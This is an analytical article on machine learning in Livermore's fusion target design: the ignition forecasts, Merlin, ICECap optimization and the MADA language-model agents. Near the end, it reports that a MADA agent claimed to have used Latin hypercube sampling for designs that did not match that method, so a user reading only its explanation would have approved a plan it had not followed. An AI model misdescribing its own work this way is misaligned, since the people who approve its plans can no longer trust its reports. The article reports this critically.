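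The abstract of the Science paper, however, states that "prior to the experiment" the model was used to predict ignition with a probability greater than 70%. Gizmodo's article about the paper, *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success*, gives the figure as 74%. But Humbird, one of the paper's authors, told Gizmodo that later changes to the model's physics had raised the probability from 50 to 70%. If that is right, the 74% is a hindcast, calculated when the result was already known, and the abstract is misleading about when the prediction was made.

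Neither the abstract nor the interview describes the changes. The team may have had good reasons for them, such as correcting an error it would have corrected whatever the outcome. Assigning a higher probability to an event that has already happened does not by itself show that a model is more accurate, although Gizmodo describes the increase as a gain in accuracy. To show that the revised model is more accurate, the team would have to test it on shots that had no influence on the revision.

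The two published estimates of the old design's chance of ignition are 17.3% and 7%, and its six failed shots are too few to show which is right. If each shot had a 17.3% chance of ignition, all six would fail about a third of the time. Six failures are only about twice as likely with a 7% chance, and the team had used at least some of those shots to build the model.

### What one success can tell

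The December result is only weak evidence for a model that gave ignition a 74% chance over one that gave it 50%. Ignition was about 1.5 times as likely under the first model (0.74/0.50), so someone who had thought the two equally credible before the shot should afterward favor the first by only about 60 to 40. Anyone who had guessed 50% without a model would have done as well as the CogSim team at predicting whether the shot would ignite.

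The result is better evidence against pessimistic forecasts, favoring a 50% forecast over a 7% one by a factor of about seven. This supports the view that the new design was a real improvement, but the designers had already reached that view using HYDRA.

If the true chance were 74%, researchers would need about 25 shots of the same design, on average, before the evidence favored that figure over 50% by 20 to 1. NIF fires about ten full-scale fusion shots a year and keeps changing the design. Soon after the success, Humbird said that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model". She hoped to test the method on the next several experiments during 2023.

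### Later shots of the same design

Kustowski and colleagues reported in a November 2023 talk that later shots with the 2.05 MJ design had "validated the predictions". They showed this in plots but did not list the forecasts and results. They were more cautious in the abstract, where they wrote that they had adapted the method to predict later experiments, which "begin to form a validation set".

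Outsiders will find it hard to judge a forecast by the shots' yields. In several experiments in early 2023, researchers deliberately used capsules they knew to be poor so that they could study how implosions fail, according to Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility earns its name for a second time* (2023). A low yield from such a capsule does not count against a forecast that assumed ordinary flaws. Slides that Exchange Monitor (2023) posted in June report three shots above 1 MJ since the previous autumn. Two were presumably the September and December shots, and the third must have failed to ignite, because the second ignition came only in July.

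The second ignition, on July 30, 2023, released 3.88 MJ from 2.05 MJ of laser energy. Abu-Shawareb and colleagues call it a repeat of the December shot, although its capsule was of better quality and about a micrometer thicker. They report a gain of 1 for another repeat in September, which is borderline for ignition.

Leaving out the deliberately poor capsules, the published record is two ignitions and one near-tie. If the September shot counts as a failure, the three results are 1.1 times as likely under a 74% chance of ignition as under a 50% chance. If it counts as a success, they are 3.2 times as likely. Both figures overstate the evidence for the 74% forecast, because they include the December shot, whose result the team apparently knew when it arrived at that number.

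NIF had repeated ignition ten times by October 2025, according to the American Physical Society (2025). Most of these shots can't test the 2022 forecast, because the designers had changed the laser energy, the capsule's thickness or the distribution of tungsten in its shell. *Igniting the future*, an article from the Polish plasma-physics institute IFPiLM, lists an ignition in October 2023 with only 1.9 MJ of laser energy, the same as in August 2021. This result would count somewhat against the 7% estimate if the target was close to the 2021 design, but the list does not describe the target.

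Variation between shots has remained large. One improved design produced 5.0 MJ in February 2025. A second shot of the same design in April produced 8.6 MJ, the highest yield that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) records for 2025. The laboratory attributes the difference to a better target and better laser delivery. The CogSim model is supposed to describe these kinds of variation, so a forecast dated before the second shot would have been a useful test of it, but Livermore's published accounts of the shot don't include one.

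### Three forecasts from 2023

Kustowski and colleagues published forecasts for three designs that nobody had yet fired. All three used 2.05 MJ of laser energy and a type of capsule due in mid-2023, which had less tungsten and a shell one micrometer thinner. One was a new baseline, another changed how the shocks merge, and the third had a thicker shell and a delayed shock. The slides label the forecasts A, B and C but don't match the letters to the designs.

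| Design | Chance of ignition | Chance of more than 1 MJ | Middle half of predicted yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 83% | 94% | 2.8–7.3 MJ |
| B | 93% | 96% | 6.0–9.9 MJ |
| C | 74% | 88% | 1.9–8.6 MJ |

Design C's 74% has nothing to do with the 74% that Spears and colleagues later published for the December 2022 shot.

These forecasts would be a better test than the December one, especially the 93% forecast, because a single failure would be strong evidence against it. But no public account appears to identify a shot that used any of the three designs. The July 2023 shot came at about the right time and used a new batch of capsules, but its shell was about a micrometer thicker than December's, which doesn't fit the slides' description of the new type.

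NIF's record yield was 5.2 MJ until April 2025, so if Livermore fired design B before then, the result fell below the middle half of the yields the team had predicted. The 8.6 MJ shot in April 2025 would fit the forecast for B, but the laboratory has not said that the shot used that design.

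## Searching for designs on Sierra and El Capitan

The 2022 and 2023 forecasts were for designs that people had already chosen. Searching for new designs by computer takes far more simulations, and Livermore's largest machines, which the ASC program buys to run weapons codes, are poorly suited to running huge numbers of small simulations. Researchers therefore had to write software to manage the simulations before they could automate the search.

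### Queuing 100 million simulations

A supercomputer normally runs a few large jobs at a time. Each user asks a scheduler for a block of processors and waits for a turn. In *Enabling Machine Learning-Ready HPC Ensembles with Merlin*, Peterson, Bay and colleagues (2019) explain that schedulers usually can't handle thousands or millions of separate launches. File systems also slow down when thousands of programs read and write at once, because the servers that track the files can't keep up.

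Their software, Merlin, puts the simulations in a central queue. Researchers reserve blocks of processors as usual, but fill them with "workers", small programs that take a task from the queue, run it and then take another. Workers can join from different jobs, or even different machines, whenever processors become free.

Merlin starts by queueing one task with instructions for creating the others, instead of queueing every simulation at once. Workers then split the simulations into smaller and smaller groups until they reach single simulations. Workers run any waiting simulation before they create more tasks, so the queue doesn't fill up faster than they can empty it. In tests with dummy tasks that only waited for one second, Merlin took about 100 seconds to queue 40 million of them, and the typical overhead was 33 milliseconds per task.

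The team ran its biggest test on Sierra while the machine was new. At the peak, 61,440 workers completed about a million fusion simulations an hour. Merlin ran these in groups of ten and later combined the results into files of 1,000, which reduced the load on the file system. About 30% of the tasks failed at first, mostly because of hardware and file system problems, so the team resubmitted them. In the end, 99.8 million simulations finished, each with 48 X-ray images, for a total of about 4.8 billion. Livermore has released a subset of the data.

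The simulations used JAG, a very simple, partly analytic physics model that has five inputs and covers only the last stages of an implosion. JAG runs on a single processor core and did not use Sierra's graphics processors, which provide most of the machine's computing power. S&TR's *Cracking the Fusion Code(s)* (2025) reports that a decade ago Livermore researchers ran 60,000 much more detailed simulations on Trinity, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. The table compares the JAG and Trinity ensembles with a design search that Peterson and colleagues ran on Lassen, another Livermore machine.

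| Machine | Simulations | Physics | Time for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity | 60,000 | two-dimensional capsule | about 6 hours on one node |
| Sierra | about 100 million | JAG | about 5 minutes on one core |
| Lassen | about 100,000 | one-dimensional HYDRA | 10–15 minutes on one core |

Trinity's nodes of this type had 32 cores, so its ensemble took roughly 12 million core-hours, compared with about 8 million for Sierra's. The Sierra run probably used less computing than the older ensemble, but it was a big advance in managing simulations. Its main product was training data for machine learning.

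The Lassen search was closer to real design work. It aimed to adjust a capsule to suit the laser pulse that NIF had delivered in an earlier experiment, while allowing for small manufacturing errors. Each round added 384 simulations: 128 near the best design so far, 128 near the best design predicted by a surrogate, and 128 between the two. The researchers also capped the implosion's speed, because HYDRA's predictions are unlikely to hold for experiments above a certain speed. The search took a few days and 25,000 processor-hours, and needed people mainly to restart it after system failures. Peterson and colleagues did not compare this with the time a designer would need.

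### Learned physics inside HYDRA

Researchers can also reduce a search's computing time by speeding up each simulation. Some have replaced one slow part of HYDRA with a neural network and left the rest of the code unchanged.

The slow part is calculating how the hohlraum's hot walls absorb and emit X-rays. The atoms there are not in equilibrium with their surroundings, so a program called Cretin has to work out how their electrons move between energy levels, and HYDRA calls it many times in each run. Kluth (2019) estimated that this can take tens of percent of the computing time in a hohlraum simulation. The network learns from examples Cretin calculated in advance. During the run, HYDRA gives the network the density, electron temperature and radiation at each point, and the network returns the absorption and emission at each X-ray energy.

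The best-documented test was a one-dimensional simulation with a hohlraum made of krypton, whose atoms are simpler than those of the gold or uranium used in real ones. According to *Transfer Learning as a Method to Reproduce High-Fidelity NLTE Opacities in Simulations* (2022), the network made the computation ten times faster, with an error of less than 1% in the radiation temperature. But *Transfer Learning of High-Fidelity Opacity Spectra in Autoencoders and Surrogate Models* (2022) gives a speedup of seven times for HYDRA simulations, and *Neural Network Surrogate Models for Absorptivity and Emissivity Spectra of Multiple Elements* (2021) gives ten times for the atomic physics alone.

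The difference matters because the network speeds up only the atomic physics. If atomic physics takes half the run time, making it ten times faster makes the whole simulation only 1.8 times faster. A sevenfold overall speedup requires atomic physics to have taken at least 86% of the original run time. That may have been true of the krypton test, but it seems high for ordinary runs, where Kluth put the share at "tens of percent."

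The gain could be larger with better atomic models. Some take hours or days for a single calculation, which is too slow to use inside HYDRA, but a network trained on their results might be nearly as fast as the present one. *Transfer Learning of High-Fidelity Opacity Spectra* projects that the gain could rise from a factor of seven to 75 or more, compared with running the detailed model directly.

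Livermore has also attached specialized AI processors to its machines, partly to see whether they can speed up physics codes in this way. In 2020 it connected an accelerator from SambaNova Systems to its Corona cluster, with ASC funding. It added another in 2023 and linked it more loosely to the laboratory's clusters so it could serve a wider range of work, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Livermore Lab, SambaNova boost computing capacity to better study nuclear-weapon physics* (2023). The article gives no measured speed for either system.

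### How ICECap chooses what to simulate

ICECap, short for Inertial Confinement on El Capitan, combines these tools in an automated search for fusion designs. Luc Peterson, the Livermore physicist who led the work on Merlin, runs the project, and the laboratory's weapons simulation program pays for it.

The search uses Bayesian optimization. A surrogate learns from the simulations so far and predicts the yield of every other design, with an uncertainty. The optimizer then has to choose between designs that look good and designs about which the surrogate knows little. One common rule is to pick the design with the highest expected improvement:

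EI(x) = E[max(0, Y(x) − Y_best)]

Here Y(x) is the uncertain yield of design x, Y_best is the highest yield found so far, and E is the average over the uncertainty. Suppose the best design so far yields 5 MJ. The surrogate predicts 5.1 MJ for a close variant, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 4.5 MJ for an unfamiliar design, with a standard deviation of 2. If the errors follow a bell curve, the expected improvement is 0.11 MJ for the variant and 0.57 MJ for the unfamiliar design. The optimizer would therefore simulate the unfamiliar design, even though it will probably yield less than 5 MJ.

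ICECap also mixes low-fidelity simulations, which take less compute, with high-fidelity ones. The low-fidelity simulations can rule out poor designs but may not identify the best one. *A Constrained Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization Method* (2025) illustrates this with one-dimensional HYDRA simulations, based on the August 2021 shot, that varied only two design settings. The low-fidelity version left out the heating from fusion, and its best design differed from the high-fidelity version's. A mixed search therefore has to estimate how the two kinds of simulation are related and run enough high-fidelity simulations to correct the low-fidelity ones.

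Humbird, Kustowski and colleagues, in *Inertial Confinement Fusion on El Capitan*, and Kustowski, Peterson and colleagues, in *Robust optimization of the ICF design on El Capitan*, describe the main parts of the search. One cycle goes roughly as follows:

1. The optimizer, called DeepOpt, proposes a batch of designs.
2. Merlin distributes simulations of the laser and hohlraum for each design. A network called Hermit handles the atomic physics.
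3. For each candidate, the system runs a small ensemble of three-dimensional simulations of the capsule alone, with flaws based partly on the variability model from earlier NIF shots.
4. The system scores each design, rewarding a high yield and penalizing sensitivity to the flaws.
5. The optimizer retrains its surrogate on the new scores and proposes the next batch.

The penalty can change which design ranks first. A capsule that yields 10 MJ when perfect but almost nothing in half of its shots is less useful than one that reliably yields 6 MJ. The penalty is only as accurate as the estimate of the flaws. Most NIF campaigns now favor a new type of capsule in which the concentration of the added metal changes gradually through the shell. Brunton (2026), the facility's director, says in *National Ignition Facility Update* that this type appears to tolerate mixing better. A model of the flaws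 in older capsules may not apply well to the new ones.

### What the search has found

ICECap's published test used the machines that preceded El Capitan. *Toward digital design at the exascale* (2024) reports that the system optimized 17 settings of a NIF hohlraum experiment at once. This took a few hundred simulations, according to LLNL's *Breaking the ICE*, while testing every combination of just two values per setting would have taken 131,072. Earlier hohlraum ensembles varied about five inputs. ICECap could handle far more because a search can skip most of the possible designs.

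The search delayed or advanced the second part of the laser pulse and thickened the capsule, adjusting the other settings to match. Designers had already made both changes in separate NIF campaigns, and the thicker capsule was part of the December 2022 design. This is reassuring because an automated search can easily exploit a fault in the code and return an absurd design. But the team already knew what a good answer looked like, so the test doesn't show that the search can find a design that people would miss. Peterson said at the time that the method worked with one-dimensional simulations and that he hoped to use two- and three-dimensional ones on El Capitan.

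That run was due in the summer of 2025. Kustowski and colleagues wrote beforehand that El Capitan would be devoted to the search, which would initially aim to find new designs for a laser energy of 1.9 MJ or confirm existing ones. They promised to present the results at a conference, but as of December 2026 Livermore does not appear to have published any, including the yield of the best design, the number of simulations or the time the search took.

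There is also no public sign that NIF has fired an ICECap design, although doing so is the project's stated goal. The laser energy should not have been an obstacle, even though NIF had temporarily lowered its maximum to 1.9 MJ because debris was damaging its optics. In February 2026, Brunton did not expect it to return to 2.05 MJ until the last quarter of fiscal year 2026. Brunton credits the two highest gains of fiscal year 2025 to the new capsules and does not mention ICECap.

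A NIF shot is needed partly because the candidate with the highest simulated yield, out of thousands, is likely to be one for which the code is too optimistic. Penalizing sensitivity to flaws helps only with flaws included in the simulation, not with physics that HYDRA gets wrong. Designers usually correct for this partially by matching the simulation to an earlier shot. *Tuning Inertial Confinement Fusion Designs Using Bayesian Optimization* (Humane, 2025) automates the matching with the same kind of search, using two-dimensional HYDRA simulations and the August 2021 measurements.

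### The three-shock design

Machine learning has also helped designers working outside this large automated search. *Exploring scenarios for enhanced fuel compression and performance* (Schmit, Weber and colleagues, 2025) presents a design that compresses the fuel with three carefully timed shocks. Its other authors are Clark, MacLaren and Annie Kritcher, who led the design of the December 2022 shot. Weber is also on the ICECap team.

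A shock heats the fuel as it passes, and hotter fuel is harder to compress. The three shocks keep this heating low, but the first must still be strong enough to melt the capsule's diamond shell. The designers compared their design with the August 2021 shot, using simulations of both:

- The peak areal density was 40% higher.
- The yield was five times as high in one dimension, with the same amount of fuel and a shell 4% lighter.
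- The yield was more than ten times as high in two dimensions, with the hohlraum included.

The tenfold increase is a ratio of two simulated yields. It is not a prediction that a real shot would produce 13.5 MJ, which is ten times the yield NIF measured in August 2021 and well above the facility's record. The ratio also depends strongly on the older design's simulated yield. That design was close to the ignition threshold, which made it very sensitive to asymmetry. This may be why the new design's advantage is larger in two-dimensional simulations than in one-dimensional ones.

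Machine learning played a limited part. The designers set the physical goals, and their tool ran several rounds of capsule simulations, trained a surrogate on them, and used it to propose changes to the capsule and the X-ray drive. Schmit and colleagues credit this tool with helping them discover the new kind of implosion. In their summary, they don't report how long the search took or compare it with a search by hand.

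### MADA and its language-model agents

In ICECap, people still write the workflow and define the score. The Multi-Agent Design Assistant (MADA) lets a designer make requests in ordinary English instead. *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (Shachar, Fernández-Godino and colleagues, 2025) describes its several agents, which are language models with access to particular software tools. A planning agent divides the request into tasks. Another agent edits the input files for MARBL, a newer Livermore physics code, and a third submits the jobs to the supercomputer and restarts any that fail. A design agent examines the results and decides what to try next. The developers limited the agents to a set of tools because they found this more reliable than letting the agents write and run any code.

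The design agent can also train a surrogate called Professor, which predicts how density, temperature and other quantities change throughout the capsule. Training it for five design settings takes about 3,000 simulations and an hour on four of the processors used in El Capitan. Professor then returns an answer in about two microseconds, compared with about five minutes for the physics code.

In the main test, the agent varied the thicknesses of five layers of a capsule. It tried 20 combinations in each of nine rounds, using Professor's graphs of fuel temperature and areal density from one round to choose the combinations for the next. By the ninth round, all 20 were above the threshold at which the fuel should ignite. The graphs came from simulations that follow the capsule only along its radius, so the test left out the lopsided implosions that spoiled many real shots.

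Professor is about 150 million times faster than the code, but it did not necessarily make this search faster. The agent tried only 180 designs. At five minutes each, simulating them directly would have taken 15 hours of computing, whereas the 3,000 simulations used to train Professor would have taken 250. The surrogate saves computing time if designers use it thousands of times, for instance to explore the capsule interactively or try different goals. Shachar and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional optimizer would also have solved the problem. They value the agent more for its flexibility and because designers can discuss its choices with it.

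People supplied the goal, the permitted range of each thickness and the test for ignition. In a sample session, the user also told the agent to list its first 20 designs, explain how it had chosen them, and wait for approval before running them. The agent replied that it had used Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each range into 20 equal parts and takes one value from each. Its list doesn't fit that description, because some parts of the first layer's range contain two values and others none. In the first ten designs, all five thicknesses also increase together, so those designs cover little of the range of possible combinations. The search still succeeded, but a user who read only the explanation would have approved a plan that the agent had not followed.

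In another Livermore demonstration, MADA turned a hand-drawn capsule diagram and a written request into a full set of input files, ran thousands of simulations and produced a new design, according to the laboratory's annual report. The report describes a specially trained language model, which *LLNL touts AI agent to help with fusion target design* (Buntz, 2025) identifies as a fine-tuned open-source model. Shachar and colleagues used general reasoning models with no extra training, so the two demonstrations probably used different versions of MADA.

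Both demonstrations used only simulations. Shachar and colleagues write that MADA will need uncertainty estimates, checks against measurements and correction with experimental data before anyone can use it to design a real experiment. They suggest transfer learning as one way to correct it.

Nuclear Engineering International's *AI speeds up fusion target design* reports that MADA replaces days or weeks of setting up jobs by hand. That is plausible, since software can quickly prepare input files and restart failed runs. But Shachar and colleagues did not time a designer doing the same task with and without MADA, or report how long people spent checking the agents' work.
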